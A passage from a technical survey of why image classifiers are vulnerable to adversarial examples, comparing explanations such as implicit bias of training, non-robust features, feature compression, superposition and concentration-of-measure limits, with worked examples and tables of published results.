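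Penalizing large weights has the same effect as starting with smaller ones, because the penalty shrinks the unused weights by a constant factor at every step and nothing in the data restores them. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, both common for CIFAR-10, 100,000 steps would shrink them about 150-fold. Image classifiers trained with such penalties are still easy to attack, so leftover initial weights are unlikely to be the main cause of their vulnerability, at least in the simple form that the theorem describes.

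### Tilted boundaries and dimpled manifolds

Several other explanations start from the data manifold, the low-dimensional set on or near which natural images are assumed to lie. It need not be flat, unlike the subspace of Melamed and colleagues. The explanations differ in where they place the boundary:

- **Boundary tilting.** In 2016 Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed that the boundary separates the classes correctly on the manifold but leans over it at a small angle, so a short step off the manifold crosses it. They analysed linear classifiers. In the example with 100 unused inputs, the angle is less than 6°.
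- **Codimension.** This is the number of dimensions of the whole space minus that of the manifold. Marc Khoury and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued in 2018 that vulnerability grows with it. Going from one unused input to 100 in the example shows why, since the attacker can add up many small contributions.
- **The dimpled manifold.** Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel proposed in 2021 that the boundary runs along the manifold itself and bends slightly to one side or the other around the images. These bends are the dimples.

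Tilting and dimples lead to different predictions. If a flat boundary is tilted toward the manifold, an image's distance from the boundary grows in proportion to how far inside its class it is. If the boundary follows the manifold, even a typical image of a cat has a boundary just above or below it. Shamir and colleagues found that the boundary follows the manifold in both synthetic and realistic datasets. The saddle-shaped boundaries that Paiton and colleagues measured are also more consistent with a bending boundary than a flat one. Codimension is compatible with both explanations, because they describe the boundary's shape and codimension is only the number of directions that lead off the manifold.

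Adversarial examples also exist on the manifold, which is a serious objection to all of these accounts. If all adversarial examples lay off the manifold, moving each image back onto it before classification would remove them. Defense-GAN does this with a generative model, yet Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 55%. This evidence is not decisive, because the generative model may describe the manifold imperfectly. Melamed and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they know the subspace exactly. Attacks that stayed inside it could still change the predicted labels, and the change in initial weights that helped against other attacks did little against these.

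Not every label change on the manifold is a mistake, because moving far enough along it turns a picture of a 3 into a real picture of an 8. The objection therefore depends on changes on the manifold that are too small to alter what an image shows. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues analysed changes on the manifold theoretically in 2018, but according to Melamed and colleagues, the 2018 analysis didn't bound the size of those changes.

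### How small weights can bring the boundary closer

Many different settings of a large network's weights classify all the training data correctly. A training method tends to reach some of these settings rather than others, and this tendency is called its implicit bias. In networks with one hidden layer, implicit bias can put the decision boundary close to the data even along directions in which the data vary.

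The proofs rely on a theorem from 2019 and 2020 by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. It concerns two-class ReLU networks trained with the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) in infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, the proportions between its weights approach a solution of the following problem, or at least a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for one:

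make the weights as small as possible, while every training example keeps an output of at least 1 on the correct side

In a linear classifier, the length of the weight vector is the steepness, so the smallest weights make the classifier more robust by putting the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) showed in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that small weights and robustness can conflict in a ReLU network.

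Their illustration has d training examples, half from each class. Example j has the value √d in position j and zeros elsewhere. Both networks in the table have one hidden neuron per example, which adds to the output for one class and subtracts from it for the other. The distances are for d = 784.

| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of neuron j | 2/d × example j | 1/d × example j |
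| Bias of each neuron | −1 | 0 |
| Output on the training examples | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 |
| Steepness on the way to the boundary | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| l2 distance to the boundary | at least 14 | at most 1.4 |

In the robust network, the negative bias keeps each neuron inactive except near its own example, so a small change to an input can affect only one neuron. The second network drops the bias so that it can use smaller weights, but this leaves the other 783 neurons exactly at their activation threshold. An attacker can move the input slightly towards all 392 examples of the other class at once, and each of their neurons pushes the output a little towards the wrong label. Both networks give the same outputs on the training data, so they have the same training loss.

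Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens generally when the training examples are nearly perpendicular to one another and not too numerous. If there are m examples and neither class is rare, a single change with a length on the order of √(d/m) flips the network's prediction on every example when it is added to one class and subtracted from the other. This change depends only on the training data, so it works on every network that this kind of training could produce, whatever the width or initial weights.

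Their experiments also tested settings the proof does not cover, using random inputs with up to 1,000 dimensions, up to d^1.5 examples, and widths from 100 to 8,000. Moving the inputs much less than √d along a single direction still flipped the predicted labels of all examples with nearly the smallest output, which made up at least 92% of the data. Width had little effect. However, the labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far lower than in ordinary practice.

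Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed the first of these weaknesses. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label, whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. The same implicit bias makes the network classify new examples correctly, even if it has far more weights than training examples. It also puts the boundary at a distance of at most order √(d/k) from the examples. Another network of the same kind classifies just as well but keeps the boundary more than √d/8 away. With 10,000 input dimensions and 100 clusters, √(d/k) is 10 and √d is 100, leaving constants aside.

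The clusters are far apart, so the data do not rule out robustness. If the clusters are also compact, a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example is accurate and keeps its decision boundary at a distance of order √d from the examples. The trained network differs because its output responds to all k cluster centres at once, much like a linear classifier. An attacker can exploit this by moving an input away from every centre with the correct label and towards every centre with the wrong one. This change lies in the subspace spanned by the data, so the mechanism can produce adversarial examples within that subspace, which leftover initial weights cannot.

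More recent work shows that the bias depends on the training setup. Adversarial logistic regression trains a linear classifier on inputs after the worst l∞ change within a fixed radius. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that gradient descent in this setting approaches the weights with the largest margin after the attack. It also proves a faster convergence rate than a 2020 proof that needed extremely small steps. For ordinary training, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length. The conditions of that proof must differ in some way from those of Frei and colleagues, so clustered data and gradient descent alone don't make a network vulnerable.

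### Scores that keep growing

Cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−g)) at a score gap of g, never reaches zero. Enlarging the weights can therefore lower the loss even after the network classifies all its training data correctly. In the setting Vardi and colleagues study, the weights grow without limit as the loss falls towards zero.

In a network with one hidden layer, enlarging all weights and biases by the same factor only rescales the output. The boundary moves when the proportions between the weights change. These changes continue as the weights grow, but gradually die out. In the theory of Vardi and colleagues, the final proportions put the boundary close to the data.

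Training sometimes makes the weights in use larger relative to the unused ones, which increases the distance to the boundary. In the last row of the earlier table, w₁ doubles while the unused weights stay at 3 or −3, and the distance also doubles, from 0.10 to 0.20. But the loss is already nearly flat by then, so with a fixed step size, w₁ takes about 19 times as long to grow from 3 to 6 as from 0.2 to 3. If training continues indefinitely, the unused weights become negligible compared with the others. Melamed and colleagues therefore explain a nearby boundary after limited training, while Vardi and colleagues explain one that remains after the initial weights no longer matter.

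In real networks, late training seems to bring the boundary closer to test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that cross-entropy on their test images began to rise after about 40 epochs, while the test error kept falling. Vulnerability rose with the cross-entropy, so stopping early gave some protection but slightly reduced accuracy. Rescaling the network's scores can explain the rising cross-entropy, because larger scores increase the loss on images the network still misclassifies. But rescaling changes no labels, and larger scores usually make gradient attacks weaker, so it can't explain the rising vulnerability. The boundary must have moved, as Mickisch and colleagues observed in their experiments.

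Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that as training continued, the loss gradient shrank on training images and grew on test images. They suggest that away from the training data, networks may return to the steep gradients they had at the start. But growing scores could produce the same pattern even if the boundary didn't move, because they flatten the loss around correctly classified images and steepen it around misclassified ones, most of which are in the test set. Measuring the score gap divided by its steepness would distinguish between the two explanations.

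### Assumptions that real networks break

Almost no network in use meets the exact conditions of the proofs. Every row of the table except the first applies those conditions to inputs with 3,072 values, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Result | Condition in the proof | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Random deep networks (Bartlett and colleagues) | The narrowest layer exceeds a high power of the logarithm of the widest | If the widest layer has 1,000 units, the narrowest needs more than 10²⁰⁰ |
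| Nearby boundary off the data's subspace (Melamed and colleagues) | Far more unused dimensions than hidden neurons | At most eight hidden neurons |
| Non-robust training on separate examples (Vardi and colleagues) | Nearly perpendicular examples | At most 1,024 examples, even if exactly perpendicular |
| Non-robust training on clusters (Frei and colleagues) | Nearly perpendicular cluster centres | At most nine clusters, even if compact and exactly perpendicular |

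These limits come from the proof methods, and the effects often occur outside them. Bubeck and colleagues found adversarial examples in random networks of ordinary width. Vardi and colleagues can replace the limit on the number of examples with a limit on how many of them have the smallest output. Melamed and colleagues saw similar boundaries in deeper networks, and their theorem on gradient size requires no limit on the number of neurons.

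The assumption that data lie exactly in a flat subspace matters more, because it doesn't hold for real images. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%, but the rest is spread over the remaining directions, so training does change the weights along those directions, though slowly. A network may even use these small variations to tell classes apart. This happens in the chessboard example of Yang and colleagues, where shifts of 0.05 in an extra dimension drew the boundary close to the data.

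The theorems about trained networks also assume one hidden layer and two classes. In a deeper network, the inputs to later layers change during training, and none of the theorems guarantees that those inputs stay in a fixed subspace or form perpendicular clusters. Convolutions apply the same weights at many positions in an image, so a weight that one part of the image leaves unchanged can still be updated by another part.

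The simplest mechanisms would also produce too few directions that lead from an image to a nearby decision boundary. If a network's scores for ten classes were nearly linear, there would be at most nine such directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50 around CIFAR-10 images. A single direction left over from random initial weights therefore can't account for the boundaries of trained image classifiers.

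## Whether the learned features explain the short distances

Random weights left over from initialization make the score gap steep in directions that carry no information about the class. A rival account holds that the gap is steep in directions that do carry such information, and that networks learn to use them because they improve accuracy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call the patterns in these directions non-robust features and trace adversarial examples to the data rather than to a fault in training.

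They define a feature as any function that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let y be 1 for one class and −1 for the other. A feature is useful if y times the feature is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each image, within the allowed radius, to make the product as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

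### Small differences that improve accuracy

Ilyas and colleagues analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions, and an example with two measurements shows the effect. Suppose the first measurement averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The class averages are ten times closer together in the second measurement, but it distinguishes the classes much more reliably. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its class A average divided by its variance, so the score gap is proportional to x₁ + 40x₂.

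| Measurements used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.2 | Distance from A's average to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 84.1% | 78.8% | 1 |
| Both | 98.7% | 9.0% | 0.12 |

The second measurement is a non-robust feature at this radius, because an attacker can change its average from 0.1 to −0.1. In the earlier example with 100 unused inputs, smaller initial weights would have moved the boundary away without reducing accuracy. Here the nearby boundary gives the highest clean accuracy, and ignoring the second measurement lowers that accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

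### Training on wrong labels

To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that looked mislabelled:

1. Train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Pick a target class for every training image, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list.
3. Change the image by at most 0.5 in l2 so that the ResNet-50 assigns it to the target class.
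4. Label the changed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

Under the next-class rule, every picture of a dog is labeled "frog". A network that learned only from what people can see would label the dogs in the test set as frogs and get almost everything wrong. The table also gives results for nine broad ImageNet classes, such as "dog" and "bird", with an l2 radius of 3.

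| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet test accuracy, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the next-class images. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that scored higher on the clean test set.

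In a second experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features. They took an adversarially trained network and, for each training image, altered an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to both in nearly the same way. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. A new network trained on the altered images in the ordinary way reached 85.4% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under attack was 48.2% at an l2 radius of 0.25 and 21.9% at 0.5, compared with 4.5% and 0% for ordinary training on the original images. When they repeated the procedure using a standard network instead to alter the images, accuracy at 0.25 was 0.8%.

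This second result is less certain. Ilyas and colleagues used up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a Carlini and Wagner loss, but their paper predates AutoAttack. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which networks trained on supposedly robust features were highly vulnerable to stronger attacks.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the perturbations in the wrong-label experiment might contain faint traces of robust features. He found that these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy obtained with random targets. The next-class version is harder to explain this way, because faint traces of the target class would have to outweigh the clearly visible features of the original class.

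Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks. A network trained on them did not learn to classify clean images. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to one classifier. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say that their results do not rule out other causes.

### Distances along informative directions

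If networks place boundaries where the data contain useful information, the boundary should be close in the directions that carry this information and far away in others. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, tested this by restricting DeepFool's perturbations to chosen directions. They began with artificial data in 100 dimensions, where only one direction separated the classes and the other 99 contained noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the attack could use any combination of the other 99.

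For photographs, nobody knows in advance which directions are informative. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore split images into spatial frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark (low) to pixel-by-pixel detail (high). On MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was much closer along low frequencies than along high ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

A short distance to the decision boundary does not by itself prove that a direction is informative, so the researchers also swapped the low and high frequencies of every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies. The architecture had stayed the same, so it cannot fully explain the short distances.

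They also removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10, keeping 16 × 16 of the 32 × 32 frequencies in each colour channel. When a network was trained on these filtered images, its decision boundary was far away along the missing frequencies. In the highest band, the distance was more than 5 for 95% of test images. Training an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for a few more epochs on the filtered images had the same effect.

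This result is evidence against leftover initial weights as an explanation. The filtered images lie exactly in a flat subspace, as in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues, but the boundary was far away in directions outside that subspace. Weight decay acts too slowly to explain the change after a few epochs at a low learning rate. Convolutions are a more likely explanation, because they apply the same weights to all frequencies, so training on low frequencies also changes the response to high ones.

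However, networks do not use every informative direction. In another artificial dataset, two directions each separated the classes perfectly, the first by a very small amount and the second in alternating bands with centres 10 apart. When the values along the first direction were below 0.2 in size, the network barely used it and relied on the bands, which allow a boundary about 5 away from the data. Above 0.5, it abruptly switched to the first direction alone, which brought the boundary much closer. Both solutions were perfectly accurate, so a close boundary was not needed to separate the classes. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suspect that training favours boundaries that let a straight line connect examples of the same class without crossing the boundary.

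### The regions a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the boundary is close because each class occupies too much of image space. They define a class's "perceptual manifold" as all images, natural or not, that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample this manifold, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability, keeping pixels within the legal range, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times per class.

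They then measure how many directions the samples spread over. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, the participation ratio is

effective dimensions = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

This measure equals 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in every direction, and 1 if all the variation is in one direction. The table includes CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For CLIP, a region contains all images that closely match a given caption.

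| Network | Total dimensions | Confident region | Natural images of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. Nearly all the samples from standard networks look like noise to people.

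Salvatore and colleagues use a simple model to connect dimension with distance. The confident region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a typical radius R, at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + (√(d/6) − R)²

where the second term counts only if √(d/6) is larger than R. Two random images differ by an average squared amount of 1/6 in each dimension. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d of the dimensions, so the whole difference remains there. In the other d dimensions, the ellipsoid covers a distance R of the gap. For CIFAR-10-sized images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions.

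The model only partly explains why the distances are so short. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while Paiton and colleagues found a median distance of just over 0.1 from real images to the nearest boundary of a standard network. Reaching a confident region for a given class is harder than crossing the nearest boundary, but this is unlikely to explain a more than 50-fold difference.

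Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from random noise to the confident region rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest-dimensional. For the "truck" class, distances from natural images followed the same pattern across networks. ImageNet networks showed similar trends.

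A basic objection is that any network's confident region has full dimension. The probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so an image with a probability above 0.9 has a small ball of such images around it, extending in all 3,072 directions. A very robust network has these balls too, and they are larger. The same is true of human perception, because people still recognize a cat after a slight change to any of the pixels. The figure of 10 applies only to natural photographs of cats, and people would accept many other images as cats.

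The participation ratio therefore measures how the samples are spread, which depends on how Salvatore and colleagues obtained them. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. If a standard network needs only a tiny change to become confident, the samples remain close to the noise they started from and the ratio stays near that value. A ratio of 3,060 then results from the short distance, so it cannot explain that distance. For the same reason, the method itself creates some correlation between the ratio and the distance from noise. The measurement would be better if each sample moved around inside the region until it no longer depended on its starting point.

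The correlation with robust accuracy does not prove causation either. Most of the 18 networks had adversarial training, which could separately increase robustness and reduce the spread. One network with a robust accuracy of 43.2% still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, close to that of the standard network, although its ratio for dogs was 1,397. A direct test would reduce the spread without using adversarial examples and then measure robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues have not run this test. They describe low dimension as a likely prerequisite for robustness.

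Their pictures are informative however one interprets the ratio. For a network with 71.1% robust accuracy, the samples for horses, dogs and deer are recognizable, and these classes have ratios of only 80 to 140. At least for these classes, raising the network's confidence produces features that people can see.

### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues argue that networks are vulnerable because they use only part of the difference between classes. The line from an image to the nearest image of another class has some length L and makes some angle θ with the gradient of the score gap. If the gap is linear, moving the full length of the line changes it by steepness × L × cos θ. An attacker who follows the gradient gets the same change by moving only L × cos θ. Rescaling the scores changes the steepness but not θ, so this account avoids the main problem with blaming steepness.

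In the example with two measurements, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the line joining the class averages is 0.12, so the boundary is 0.12 away instead of about 1. Compression and non-robust features can therefore describe the same boundary, but the two explanations differ on whether accuracy requires a close boundary. Gao and colleagues see a non-robust feature as a fragment of a larger, robust difference, so removing it from the data would also remove something a robust classifier needs.

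They prove that the loss of distance can reach a factor of √d for d-dimensional inputs. In one case, d random points each form their own class, and a rule that picks the nearest point tolerates changes of about √(d/2). A network that gives each training point a score of exactly 1 for its own class and 0 for all others tolerates only changes of a constant size, however large d is. Requiring these exact scores is a strong assumption. A linear classifier with a suitable constant added to each score can reproduce the nearest-point rule, and cross-entropy does not require the other scores to be zero.

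Gao and colleagues also trained networks on inputs that mix d random bits, only one of which determines the label. With 12 bits, ReLU networks tolerated about 33% of the change that the best classifier could tolerate. With 17 bits, they tolerated about 15%, almost exactly the value predicted from the angle. This match mainly shows that the networks were close to linear, since the measured and predicted values are equal by geometry when the gap is linear. The small percentages are more important, because the classes were far apart and having the boundary so close to the inputs did not improve accuracy. Gao and colleagues also report a good match for networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet.

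### Features that share directions

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with 500 units has only 500 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 500 features if their directions overlap slightly. This works well when few features are active at once. Nelson Elhage and colleagues called it superposition in 2022 and suggested a link to adversarial examples.

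With three features at angles of 120° in a plane, the network's reading of the first feature is

a₁ − a₂/2 − a₃/2

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the true strengths of the features. An attacker can lower this reading without touching the first feature, by slightly strengthening the other two. With hundreds of overlapping features, many tiny changes add up.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could control how much features overlap. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so the true label is known even after an attack. A linear network passes the evidence through a narrow layer. When this layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. When they kept the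 layer width fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell.

The attacks also pointed in the direction the theory predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence, because the predicted direction is the gradient of the score gap, and a gradient attack on any linear network would follow it. The rate at which attacks transferred between networks is more specific evidence, rising from 5% when the features were independent to 98% when correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange their features alike.

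Results for image classifiers were mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which apply attention to patches of an image, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps between class directions in that layer to predict how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, because the ten class directions no longer had to overlap. Strong weight decay could produce a similar effect without a narrow layer.

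Overlap between classes therefore cannot be the main reason ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable. Overlap between features in earlier layers might still matter, as might overlap between classes in an ImageNet classifier such as ResNet-18, which has to distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

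Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be a primary cause of adversarial examples. In toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 units, they increased superposition by making the features rarer, and vulnerability generally rose. Adversarial training reduced superposition. But robustness also depended on how the features were arranged, and vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs.

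For ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis had to measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, on ResNet-18 networks with different amounts of adversarial training. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition because they could think of no other explanation. But the account of Ilyas and colleagues predicts the same result, since a network that doesn't use faint patterns has less to represent. In the last stage of the network, images altered by a many-step attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. This fits superposition, but it does not show that overlap between features made the attack possible.

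### Predictions that separate the explanations

The table compares these explanations with the two from the theory of training.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover initial weights | The boundary stays close in directions the data never use | True in small networks, false for CIFAR-10 without high frequencies |
| Implicit bias of training | An equally accurate network could have a distant boundary | Proved for some artificial data, open for photographs |
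| Non-robust features | Attack patterns help another network classify clean images | True on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with exceptions |
| Feature compression | The gradient makes a large angle with the line to the nearest other class | True in small networks, and reported for MNIST and ImageNet |
| Superposition | Reducing overlap moves the boundary away | True in toy networks, untested in ordinary classifiers |
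| Large confident regions | Reducing their spread is enough to raise robust accuracy | Untested |

The wrong-label experiment is strong evidence against leftover weights as the only cause, because a second network could not learn anything about the classes from perturbations that only reflected random weights. It does not rule out implicit bias, because in the theory of Frei and colleagues, an attack moves an input towards the cluster centres of the wrong class. The perturbations therefore carry information about the classes, even though a boundary far from the inputs could separate the clusters. Gorton and Lewis also expect perturbations to be informative under superposition, because the perturbations combine features that the network uses.

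If the boundary is close to photographs because of implicit bias, a better training method could move it away without losing accuracy, which would be impossible if non-robust features were the cause. Telling the two explanations apart therefore requires knowing how accurate a classifier can be when its boundary is far from photographs. Adversarially trained networks do lose accuracy on unperturbed photographs, but too little data or too small a network could have the same effect.

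## Whether the data or the size of the network rule out robustness

If every accurate classifier had a boundary close to most photographs, no training method could prevent adversarial examples. Researchers have tried to prove such limits from the properties of the data or the size of the network. In a space with thousands of dimensions, some show, a classifier that makes even a few errors has one close to almost every input. Others show that a network needs a minimum number of parameters to fit its training data without being steep. How far these results apply to image classifiers depends on whether photographs and real networks meet their assumptions.

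### Concentration of measure

Suppose inputs have 3,072 values, like CIFAR-10 images, and each value is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of an input is then a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so nearly all inputs have a length of about √3,072 ≈ 55.

Now suppose a classifier gets 1% of these inputs wrong. The errors are as far as possible from the other inputs if they all lie beyond a flat cut, for example where the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. But half of all inputs have a first value above 0, and an attacker can push any of these past the cut by adding at most 2.33 to that one value. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, from the 1970s, shows that no other shape keeps the errors further away:

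if a region holds a share Φ(a) of the inputs, at least a share Φ(a + r) lies within a distance r of it

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. Since Φ(−2.33) is 1% and Φ(0) is 50%, at least half of the inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of any region that contains 1% of them, and 99% lie within 4.65.

A change of 2.33 is about 4% of the typical length of an input. If each input had two values instead of 3,072, the typical length would be about 1.4, and the same change would be longer than a typical input. This is because the length of the inputs grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, while their spread in any single direction stays at about 1. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Making fewer errors increases the distance only slowly, because doubling the distance from 2.33 to 4.65 requires reducing the error rate from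 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

In photographs, though, neighbouring pixels get brighter and darker together instead of varying independently, so the images spread much further in some directions than in others. For Gaussian data with unequal spread, the limit is 2.33 times the largest standard deviation in any direction. CIFAR-10 values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, which gives a total variance of about 192, and 98 directions account for 90% of it. At least one direction therefore has a standard deviation of 1.3 or more, which raises the limit to at least 3. Paiton and colleagues measured a median distance of just over 0.1 for a standard network, which concentration alone can't explain.

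### Errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested trained networks against a limit of this kind. Their data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one class at radius 1 and the other at radius 1.3. They proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest misclassified point on it is at most of the order of

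Φ⁻¹(accuracy) / √(number of dimensions)

For an accuracy of 99%, this is 2.33/22.4 ≈ 0.10. The proof places no conditions on the classifier.

A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. An error rate of 1 in 10 million would limit the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.23, so the network's few errors were close to typical points largely because of the geometry. Networks of very different sizes also came close to the limit for their error rates.

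This limit does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, which is possible on this dataset. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simple network that computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 coordinates. With unlimited data, it separated the spheres perfectly. With a million examples, more than 300 of its 500 weights were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs, yet its estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The errors in the weights average out for a typical point, but an attacker can move the point towards a coordinate whose weight is wrong.

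On MNIST, the error rate does not determine the distance in this way. Gilmer and colleagues cut across the direction in which the digits vary most to construct a region that holds 1% of the images but is 6.59 away from them on average. A region cut across a direction with very little variation held 0.01% of the images and was only 0.084 away. An ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The distance therefore depends far more on where the errors are than on how many there are, and the network's errors could be five times as far away without becoming rarer.

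### How widely a class is spread

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument to images whose values run from 0 to 1, which fill a cube with one dimension per value. Let U be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, relative to an even spread. If a classifier assigns that class's label to at most half of the cube, then the share of the class that is misclassified or within an l2 distance ε of another label is at least

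1 − U × e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and at a distance of 1 the formula gives 99.97%. The diagonal of the cube is 55 for CIFAR-10-sized images, so almost every image in such a class would be very close to another label.

The result depends heavily on U. The table applies the formula to classes spread evenly over a smaller cube with 3,072 dimensions. At distances below the one in the last column, the formula gives a negative share, so it sets no limit.

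| Part of its range that each value uses | U | Distance at which a limit appears |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 3 × 10¹³ | 2.1 |
| 90% | 10¹⁴¹ | 7.1 |
| 50% | 10⁹²⁵ | 18.4 |

Photographs are far more concentrated than the distributions in the first three rows, since the colour of one pixel largely determines the colour of the next. Even in the last row, the theorem allows robustness up to a distance of 18.4, which is equivalent to changing every value by a third of its full range. For l∞ changes of 8/255, the formula gives no limit even when U is 1.

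The number of pixels doesn't by itself limit robustness either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b copies. They proved that if every classifier is vulnerable to a certain l2 change on the original digits, every classifier is equally vulnerable to a change b times as long on the enlarged ones. The enlarged digits have b² times as many pixels, so the change per pixel is the same. In their experiments, the l2 changes that fooled adversarially trained networks doubled in length each time the image width doubled, as predicted.

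MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 have 3,136 values, about as many as CIFAR-10 images, but CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the greater variety within CIFAR-10 classes, which lowers U and tightens the limit. This is plausible, but the comparison used trained networks, and CIFAR-10 is also harder to learn. The researchers consider the question in their title ill-posed, because any limit depends on the data, the norm and the size of the changes allowed.

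### Images from a generative model

A low-dimensional data manifold makes the density infinite, so the cube theorem gives no limit. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, avoid this problem by assuming that a generative model turns random Gaussian numbers into images. If the generator is smooth, a small change in those numbers causes a small change in the image, and the Gaussian inequality then applies to the numbers. When no class covers more than half of the images, the share of images with another label within a distance r is at least

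1 − 1.25 × e^(−(r/L)²/2)

where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. At r = 2L this is 83%. If the generator takes many random numbers but L is small, a distance of 2L is short compared with a typical image.

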